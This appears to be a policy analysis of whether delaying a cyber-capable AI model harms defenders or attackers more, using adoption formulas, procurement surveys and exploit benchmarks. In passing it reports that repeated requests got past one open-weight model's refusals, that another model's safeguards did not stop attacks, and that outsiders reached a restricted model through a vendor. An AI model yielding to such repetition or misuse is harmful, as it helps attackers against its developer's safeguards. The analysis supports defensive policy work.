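Strong coding models can also remove whole classes of flaw from old software by rewriting it in safer languages. Many flaws in C and C++ are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these automatically. In Rust, an oversized copy like the one in FreeBSD would normally stop with an error instead of overwriting the memory that follows. Anthropic's June announcement of the larger Glasswing programme lists rebuilding old code in such languages as a use for Mythos-class models, but Anthropic gives no results.

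Some of Wu and colleagues' tasks resemble the rebuilding of old code. Agents rebuilt whole sections of a project, usually thousands of lines, from a description. Their code worked less often than when they filled in a single function, but it was both working and secure at least as often. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code nearly a third of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in missing code tends to follow the structure of the surrounding code and so reproduces the old flaw, which fits what Sun and colleagues found. A rebuild from a description might therefore carry over fewer flaws than a line-by-line translation. However, neither study tested translation between languages, and a safer language does not fix a missing permission check.

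A machine-checked proof shows that a program behaves well on every input of a stated kind, not just the inputs somebody tested. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

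The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program checked it. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

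The proofs cover only the test programs, so a function that the tests never call could still contain a memory error. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and are compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. For most of the libraries, they don't show that the code does the right thing, so a library that accepted forged certificates, as wolfSSL did, could still pass if it had no memory errors. The Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, has a stronger proof, which shows that it follows its published specification.

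In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs common and argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it. The remaining difficulty is stating the right thing to prove. A weaker model will fail more often and cost more per proof, but any proof that passes is as good as one from a stronger model. If withholding the stronger model delays a library's proof by six weeks, the library keeps its old flaws for six weeks longer, but the delay adds no new ones.

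## Does slow procurement make the defenders' loss small?

Slow adoption seems to make a short delay harmless, because a company that needs four months to approve a new AI tool would not have used it in the first six weeks anyway. Kale (2026) makes a similar point in *The waitlist is not the control*: "Vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI."

But if the four-month approval process can begin only when the tool is released, the company still loses six weeks of use. These are the six weeks after approval would otherwise have come, rather than the first six after release.

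### Counting the right six weeks

Let A(t) be the adoption curve, the share of potential users who have started using the model t months after its release. Let T be the length of the delay, and let H be the time from the planned release date until an equivalent model is available anyway.

Without a delay, total use up to H is the area under the curve from 0 to H. With a delay, the same curve starts T months later, so only the part from 0 to H − T fits in before the equivalent arrives. The lost use is the difference:

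E = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = H − T to t = H

If the model is delayed by T months, the defenders' loss over a period of H months is T multiplied by average adoption in the last T months of that period. Early adoption hardly affects the loss unless H is short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption rises by 5 percentage points a month and the delay lasts 1.5 months. Adoption averages 3.75% in the first six weeks after release, so counting only those weeks gives a loss of 0.06 months of full use. But if an equivalent arrives six months after release, defenders lose the last six weeks of that period, when adoption climbs from 22.5% to 30%. The loss is then 0.39 months, as in the earlier worked example. If the equivalent arrives after 12 months, the loss is 0.84 months.

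The calculation is simpler for a single company. If it needs L months to start using a model, it loses H − L months, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of T. The table also includes a company whose purchase takes 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months.

| Months of full use lost to a 1.5-month delay | H = 1.5 | H = 6 | H = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group whose adoption rises 5 points a month | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
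| Company that starts a 16-week purchase when the model comes out | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same company, if it starts on the planned release date anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instant adopter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If H is six months, a company that takes 16 weeks to complete a purchase loses exactly as much as one that starts using the model on the first day.

The intuition is right in the first column, where an equivalent arrives just as the delay ends. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Opus 5 about six weeks later, on 24 July. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5. If Anthropic had held back only Fable 5 until late July, slow companies would have lost very little. A pause on all of a developer's new models would hold back the equivalent too, so H would depend on how soon rivals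 catch up and whether a company's rules allow it to use the rival's model.

In practice, companies also make procurement decisions at intervals. Suppose a review board meets every three months, and release dates fall at random between meetings. A six-week delay makes half of the companies miss a meeting and wait another three months, while the other half lose no time. The average loss is still six weeks. Many companies could therefore truthfully report that the delay made no difference to them, even though slow procurement had not reduced the average loss for the group.

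### When slowness does absorb the delay

The most important exception, shown in the third row of the table, is that a company can be ready on the same date as before if it continues its approval work during the delay. For the group with gradual adoption, the loss then falls to 0.06 months whatever H is, because only companies that would have started within the first six weeks have to wait. If companies complete only three weeks' worth of preparation in the six weeks, the loss is a little over 0.2 months with H at six.

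Much of the work can go ahead without the model. A new customer has to check how the supplier handles data, agree a contract and decide who may connect the tool to which systems, and can do all this with a model already on sale. Nor is an unreleased model needed for the first or longest-term step recommended in an April security briefing, described in Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. The first was for organisations to point AI agents at their own code "this week", and the longest-term was to set up a permanent team for finding and handling vulnerabilities within 12 months.

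Testing the new model is harder to do early. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how a company that makes tools for programmers changes models. Each team evaluates the new model on its own features, releases it gradually behind a switch, and watches for problems. Customers can't begin this evaluation while the developer withholds the model from everyone. Managers may also be reluctant to pay to prepare for a product with no release date. E depends heavily on how much companies prepare during a delay, which nobody seems to have measured.

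The other exception is a team with a long repair backlog. It loses little when a better model for finding flaws arrives late, because it fixes only a small share of the flaws it finds. Slow procurement isn't the reason, since the team would lose little even if it could adopt the model on the first day.

### Buying from a new supplier

Purchases of AI tools from a new supplier are about as slow as the argument supposes. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) reports a June survey by Levelpath, whose software manages company purchasing. Of AI purchases worth more than $10,000, 72% took 11 weeks or longer, compared with 57% of traditional software purchases. Of the buyers, 58% involved seven or more people in an AI purchase, and 58% said that security review, the most common obstacle, had delayed or derailed a purchase in the past year.

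Levelpath profits if companies think their purchasing is too slow. Most respondents worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so small firms may well be quicker. According to IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?*, the survey measured time from the first sign of a need to final approval. Part of that time can pass before a model is released. A company that noticed in April that it needed AI code review could have been well into its purchase by June.

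The same article cites another survey, in which 45% of US software buyers said their original need had become irrelevant before they reached a decision. Those buyers fit the argument that slow companies lose nothing when a model is withheld, though only because they took too long to decide.

Work can't always start after final approval, either. EMA's *The State of AI Friction* (2026) reports on an April survey of 152 IT and security leaders. At 82.9% of their organisations, security or compliance reviews had delayed an AI project on its way into production, and most of those delays lasted a month or longer. More than 80% had at least occasionally deployed AI agents with reduced abilities because of security concerns. Such a company has formally adopted the model but can't make full use of it.

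Government has traditionally been slower still. Cloud services generally have to pass the security checks of a programme called FedRAMP before US agencies can use them. When the White House called for reform in 2024, authorisation took over a year on average. GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, says it has cut this to about five weeks. That is shorter than the delay under discussion, but FedRAMP (2025) gives it as the typical time to review an application in its queue, which excludes the supplier's earlier work. GSA (2025) also announced a separate fast track for AI services, which was open to companies able to meet the requirements within two months of qualifying.

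The waits seem to be shrinking. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a separate cloud for US agencies and regulated industries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received high-security approval there on 23 May 2025, eleven months after Anthropic released it (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval*, 2025). The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took about four and a half months, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025). AWS (2025) added Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, within about two months of its release. By September 2026, AWS (2026) was offering government customers Claude Fable 5.1 while it was still Anthropic's most capable model. But when AWS (2026) added GPT-5.4 in June, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 elsewhere.

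### Switching to a new version

A company that already has a contract can skip most of the procurement process. Even in government, the slow part is usually the first approval. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for programmers had passed FedRAMP's checks. Agencies could later use the GPT-5.6 models under the same approval. A source told Nextgov/FCW that this was because the certification applies to the service (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026).

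Many businesses are already in this position. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from the payments company's customers, 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July and 39.7% paid OpenAI. In the spring, Ramp (2026) found that 52% of the businesses using either company used both.

Some of them change versions very fast. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which more than 200,000 teams send requests to hundreds of AI models. Customers can switch models by editing one line. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July, 81% of the text passing through the gateway went to models that had not been on it six months earlier. But teams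 that choose a gateway built for easy switching are not typical.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers more than a thousand organisations whose AI applications the company monitors. In its first month, 17% of them used Sonnet 4.6. In March 2026, 19% still ran Sonnet 4.5 and 22% still ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Companies seem to add new models much faster than they retire old ones. Slow retirement matters less for code review, because a security team can start checking code with a new model while the customer-service chatbot stays on the old one.

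Large companies can adopt new models quickly too. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Of the companies using OpenAI's models, 46% had GPT-5.2 in production by the end of January, about seven weeks after its release. Of Anthropic's customers, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, both released the previous autumn. The survey included only people already deploying AI, and Wang, Kahl and Xu work for an investor in OpenAI.

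If those customers' adoption rose steadily to 46% over seven weeks and then stopped, a six-week delay would make them lose 0.30 months in the first six weeks alone, and 0.69 months under the full formula with H at six. That is almost twice the loss of the invented group with gradual adoption. However, any production use counted as adoption, so a company could qualify by using the newest model for marketing copy long before it let the model work on its code. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that only 28% of the security leaders it surveyed in 2026 had AI in mature production.

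The fastest companies start using a new model on the day it is released. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes a small group of customers who test each new Claude model a few days before its release, partly so that they can offer it to their own users as soon as it comes out. For these customers, E is the length of the delay. If one of them makes a tool for programmers, the tool's users can get the new model almost as quickly without making a new purchase.

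### Price can slow adoption more than paperwork

Claude Fable 5 started strongly but then disappointed. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in the four days before the June shutdown, Fable 5 drew 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. Ramp found that in the month after the model returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Fortune reported that its share of spending had stalled at 11% by late August.

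Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blames the price. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Kharazian reports in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) that some companies have since set company-wide defaults that steer work away from the most expensive models.

Opus 5's quick start fits this explanation. In Ramp's figures for July, which Willison (2026) lists, it accounted for 3.5% of spending although it was on sale for only the last eight days of the month. If spending was even through the month, that is equivalent to about 14% over a full month, half of Opus 4.8's 28%. Customers can evidently switch models within days when they like the price.

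If adoption of an expensive model stops at 6%, the group loses only 0.09 months of full use from a six-week delay, however long H is. This is a better argument for a small loss than slow procurement, because customers who find a model too expensive won't catch up later. But a share of tokens is a poor measure of use for security. A sensible team would run a cheap model over all its code and save the expensive one for difficult cases. It could then get nearly all the benefit of Fable 5 while using it for 6% of its tokens.

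The model's return on 1 July also gives a slight hint about whether companies prepare during a delay, though four days of use before the shutdown are too few for a reliable comparison. Daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, and it might have jumped if many companies had used the 18 days to get ready. But nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before, so some of them may well have been getting ready while most of the first group lost interest.

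### The average company is the wrong one to look at

AI use is extremely uneven. In July, the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data spent a median of more than $7,000 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $11.95. An average adoption curve gives these businesses equal weight, but their importance for security depends on how much software each one protects.

In another invented example, five of 100 companies are software makers that use a new model immediately and lose the full 1.5 months. The other 95 are slow to adopt it and lose 0.2 months each. The simple average loss is 0.27 months. If the five makers' products account for 60% of the protection at stake, the weighted loss is 0.98 months, nearly four times as much, so the simple average makes the delay look less harmful than it is.

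Fast companies probably also turn more of a model's output into installed patches. If the makers' conversion rate is 0.36 and everyone else's is 0.05, multiplying the average conversion rate by the average lost use understates the loss by about 30%, even with the right weights. An accurate estimate has to calculate each group's loss separately and then add them.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the two ends of this range. "Leading-edge" companies take cyber risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before the flawed version reached users. "Trailing-edge" organisations rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of British businesses had a policy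 of applying security updates within two weeks, only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone put this down to more than laziness. Attacks have needed skilled people, who are scarce, so a dull company with poor defences could reasonably hope that nobody would bother to attack it. Such companies tend to spend more on security only after an attack succeeds. AI undermines that hope by making each additional attack cheaper, but a company that waits for an attack before investing won't adopt a new model within six weeks of its release.

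A trailing-edge organisation therefore loses little on the software it writes itself when a model is withheld, because it would not have used the model in time and attackers don't get the model either. The slow-procurement argument is strongest in this case, which applies to many organisations.

But most of them also run software from leading-edge companies, and a customer's slowness doesn't cancel a delay in the supplier's patches. Suppose a hospital installs every patch four months after its supplier releases it. If losing a model makes the supplier six weeks late with a patch, the hospital gets it after five and a half months. The hospital is exposed for six extra weeks, as is a customer who installs patches overnight. The delay makes no difference only for patches that the hospital would never have installed.

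### Power plants, hospitals and the call for urgency

Some equipment can't be patched at short notice. A factory or water utility may have to stop a physical process to update the computers that control it, so it saves its patches for a planned shutdown. If shutdowns happen once a year, a patch that arrives six weeks late will usually still make the same one. About one in eight will miss it and wait another year. The average delay is again six weeks, but it falls entirely on the plants that miss the shutdown.

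OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months" and urges every organisation to treat its defences with the urgency of a security incident. An obvious objection is that some organisations are too slow to respond this way. A plant that updates its controllers once a year or a hospital with two IT staff can't do much with a surge of newly found flaws.

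For systems that nobody can patch without disrupting essential services, OpenAI proposes "compensating controls", which block an attack but leave the flawed software in place. For example, an operator that knows about a flaw can sometimes cut the vulnerable controller off from the wider network in days. So slow patching reduces the value of a model that writes patches more than the value of one that finds flaws, whereas the reverse is true for open-source maintainers.

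Such operators may not need the strongest model. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), published three days after the June shutdown, reported that experts had been trying to tell industrial operators this. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint thought people were "hyper-focusing" on Mythos and on finding vulnerabilities. His own team used language models for drudgery such as writing and analysing long reports, and he suggested that industrial security teams do the same. Models already on sale can do such work, so for these operators both the capability gain and the lost use may be small.

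OpenAI's letter supports this in one respect, since it recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems. OpenAI sells both, and benefits if organisations hurry. But if the warning is right that defenders have limited time to make repairs before attackers get much stronger models, the adoption formula still applies, with H as that time. A group that adopts at 5 points a month would lose 0.39 months of use to the delay by a six-month deadline, not 0.06.

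The letter also calls for governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to AI through trusted security providers, with hands-on help. Slow procurement by the hospitals themselves would then matter much less. If one provider checks systems for 500 hospitals, it can use the model for all of them under a single contract, so the speed of adoption depends on the provider. The hospitals would be better protected, but they would also lose more whenever a developer withheld the provider's best model.

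## What attackers lose, and how easily they switch

A delay helps only if attackers lose something from it. The worked example used two invented values for attackers' capability gain and assumed they would have used the withheld model fully from the first day. Tests from 2026 give some idea of the real gain, and reports of actual attacks give some idea of whether attackers would have used the model at all.

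An attacker who can't get the withheld model can fall back on a rival company's closed model or on an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that came out earlier. One part of the test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Some suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task.

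The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model tried it ten times.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model with the hacking skill for the next step may also stall there because it can't keep track of a long job.

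The gap in ability can grow even as the lag shrinks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. A model eight months behind has half the leaders' ability if abilities double every eight months, but a model only five and a half months behind has about 44% if they double every 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI warns that its July result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

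Open-weight models had not fully caught up with the best closed models by the middle of the summer. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it about three months earlier.

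### Why the lag is not a switching time

An attacker doesn't need four to seven months to switch, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 today. GLM-5.2 is weaker than the withheld model, and an attacker who switches to it will wait some months for an open-weight model as good as the withheld one.

That wait is H in the adoption formula, the time until an equivalent is available anyway. Since four months is much longer than six weeks, an equivalent open-weight model will usually not arrive during a six-week delay. An attacker who would have used the closed model from the first day therefore loses all six weeks of use. The value of that use depends on how much more capable the closed model is than the weaker tool. In Commey's illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers wait 13 months on average for an adequate substitute, about twice as long as AISI's lag suggests.

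Attackers who use only open-weight models may still lose something when a closed model is delayed. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading US models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Suppose a closed model was due in January and a comparable open-weight model in June. If the closed model comes out six weeks late, distillation also starts six weeks late, and the open-weight model may slip to July. These attackers would then lose several weeks of use, months after the delay had ended. The effect would be smaller if the open-weight company relied mostly on its own research.

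Changing models can also mean rebuilding tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models on their own understates the danger, because the risk depends on the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and benefits if the threat looks large, but Cloudflare's experience with finding flaws supports the point about harnesses. Attackers who have tuned their software to one model have to test and adjust it for the next, while those whose software accepts any model may only need to change a setting.

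### Building an exploit is harder to replace

AISLE's tests showed that small, cheap models can spot some serious flaws when someone points them at the right code. Turning a known flaw into a working attack is a harder test of whether a model can replace the withheld one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts in web pages. The models also received the patch for each flaw, as an attacker would once it was public. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete exploit for one of these flaws, so they are not easy to exploit.

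The benchmark divides the work into 16 milestones. A model has to make V8 run the faulty code and then crash. It then has to turn the crash into controlled access to memory, first inside the walled-off area where V8 keeps scripts and then outside it. At the last milestone, the model runs code of its choice and controls the program.

The eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, got to the last milestone. It did so on one flaw, when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview got there on 18 of the 41 flaws. The public models did best on flaws where V8 mistakes one type of data for another in WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. They never gained any control over memory on flaws in V8's compiler, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds of flaw.

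Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models partway through a run, but no public model reached the last milestone. Better preparation helped weaker models make up part of the difference in finding flaws, but it seems to help much less with hard exploits.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with different results for GPT-5.5. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an attack that could read a protected secret. The table shows how many exploits three kinds of model completed in the two benchmarks. The Kimi K3 figure comes from AISI and CAISI.

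| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | 157 | 120 | GLM-5.1: 4 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 18 | 1 | Kimi K3: 0 |

For an attacker who has to use an open-weight model instead of Mythos Preview, g is about 0.97 on the first test and 1 on the second. With GPT-5.5 as the fallback, g is about 0.94 on ExploitBench but could be as low as 0.30 on ExploitGym. (The totals alone would suggest 0.24, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview only 12. At most 110 of GPT-5.5's successes can therefore be tasks that Mythos Preview also solved.)

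Much of the difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how well the targets were protected. Lee and Brumley left all of V8's normal protections on. The ExploitGym totals come from runs with standard protections off, and Wang and colleagues found that turning them on reduced success substantially. So GPT-5.5 looks like a fair substitute for attacking weakly protected software, but a poor one when the software is hardened. Criminals with ordinary access would also do worse with GPT-5.5 than these figures suggest, because Wang and colleagues had special access with the safeguards disabled.

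These gains are mostly larger than the estimates for flaw-finding, where g was roughly 0 to 0.3 against a rival of the same generation. But the lead over other closed models did not last long. By July, the most capable models in CAISI's comparison averaged 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. An attacker with unguarded access to one of these models would have lost much less if another had been withheld.

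### Cheap models can be expensive

Open-weight models are cheap for easy work. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, it paid $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

On hard tasks, the cost of a success includes the failed attempts. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 cost an average of $6.39 per task over the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.5 cost $34.55. But GLM-5.1 succeeded only four times in 898 tasks, so each working exploit cost about $1,430, compared with about $260 for GPT-5.5. Withholding a strong model therefore raises costs for an attacker who needs a new exploit, since the more expensive model would save them money. It may not affect an attacker who only wants to try familiar tricks on many targets at all, because the cheaper model would already save them money.

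### A network that the previous model could not break

In December, AISI reported on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Unlike the older network, which had weak defences and a planned route for the attacker, Zero Energy has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on one machine in the network, with no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

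AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models tested guesses about how the systems worked and built or repaired tools as they went.

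GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A model can therefore be nearly as good as the best on a poorly defended network and useless on a well-defended one. For an attacker who wanted to break into something like Zero Energy and had GPT-5.6 Sol as a fallback, g would have been 1.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways and harder in others. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But real networks are larger and full of old, forgotten systems. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, so these differences matter more for predicting real break-ins than for comparing the models. AISI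 ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### What attackers have been using

Real attackers have used both closed and open models. Just Security describes a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, a closed and monitored product, against about 30 organisations. They got into only a handful, using fairly unsophisticated hacking tools, and Anthropic exposed them.

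Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers had taken software that security teams use to test their own defences and "combined [it] with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools.

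None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The tools worked fast, tried everything and cost little, but they were easy to detect. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

This supports the idea that attackers can manage without the best model, at least for attacks of this kind. It is less clear that they are content with open-weight models, because if those were good enough for everyone, attackers would have little reason to buy illegal access to closed ones. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also reports attackers breaking into AI software and stealing credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Some people who use the stolen accounts may just want cheap AI, so the thefts are only weak evidence of demand from attackers.

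Garrity's main figures cover flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck added 495 of these to its list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings.

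Attackers did get faster by one measure. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Some of this drop may come from the surge in publications, since adding new flaws to a list lowers the average age of the flaws on it. The number of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, close to Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

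Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted flaw-finding has been overhyped. The figures suggest that attackers were exploiting the many new flaws more slowly than researchers were publishing them. But the figures end in June, when Fable 5 was on sale for four days before the shutdown, and evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw is published. The figures also count each flaw once, no matter how many organisations attackers used it against.

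That last point helps explain the autumn reports. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in known flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. If attackers are using AI mainly to hit more victims through familiar weaknesses, attacks can rise steeply while the number of newly exploited flaws rises slowly. Withholding one very strong model would have prevented few of those attacks, because the attackers were already managing with cheaper models.

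### States, criminals and beginners

The claim that attackers switch freely is most plausible for large states. They can pay for the hardware to run the biggest open-weight models in private, and their own experts can do much of what a weaker model can't. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, who used to work for Britain's signals intelligence agency, as saying that the machines leading closed models need "are functionally supercomputers". Tait was explaining why such a model could not escape and run elsewhere, but the expense would also discourage a small group, though not a large intelligence agency, from running a model of that size in secret.

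Large states still lose some speed and scale, because their experts can work on only a limited number of targets at once. Smaller states may lose more. Just Security predicts that models like Mythos Preview will bring high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups, which lack a large staff to do the work without a model.

Organised criminals have to make money, and many can do so by attacking large numbers of poorly defended organisations. A model's price may matter more to them than its skill. At AISI's prices, 1,000 runs as long as its network test would cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.5, $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got the least far. If a developer closes a criminal's account, an illegal reseller may supply another. But resellers can't sell access to a model that the developer withholds from everyone, because there are no customer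 accounts to steal.

Selective access still leaves some accounts that outsiders can exploit. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. This shows that outsiders can reach a model even when it has only a few dozen approved users, and that some were willing to go to some trouble to do so.

Beginners can't easily build an attack harness or fix one when it breaks, so they depend on products that work straight away. The tools in the NCSC's report have made this less of an obstacle, and the safeguards on open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network.

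AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and provides initial access. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. A patient beginner therefore has a usable substitute for the withheld model against weak targets. But each noisy attempt gives the victim another chance to notice, and a beginner may not be able to get initial access.

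Among attackers, smaller governments and ambitious criminal groups probably have the most to lose from a delay, because they want to attack well-defended targets but don't have enough experts to do it themselves. Large states have the experts, and many criminals and beginners attack targets for which a cheap model is good enough. Nobody has measured how much harm these smaller governments and ambitious groups would do with a stronger model, so v is very uncertain for the attackers with the largest g.

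### Would attackers use a monitored model at all?

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting closed models does more harm than good. In Saxe's view, attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a closed model because the developer's staff will watch and block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and train them further for hacking. Skilled and well-funded teams can already get into any organisation they want. If all this is right, withholding a closed model takes little from attackers but deprives defenders, who are more numerous and have far more computing power, of their best tool.

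Saxe adds that for several years attackers have had AI to help them deceive people, but it hasn't transformed their operations. Saxe therefore wants developers to make closed models widely available while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse, and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models too.

Saxe's first argument is about E in the formula. If attackers would never have used the model, they lose no use of it, however large g is. The evidence is mixed. The NCSC's account of cheap open models fits the argument well, but the hackers who chose Claude Code in 2025 don't, nor do the customers of illegal resellers, who use closed models through somebody else's account.

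Being a few months behind is a small handicap for an attacker using familiar weaknesses, but a very large one for an attacker who needs an exploit for a hardened browser. Further training might narrow that gap, and AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But a slight underestimate would not explain the difference between 0 and 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws.

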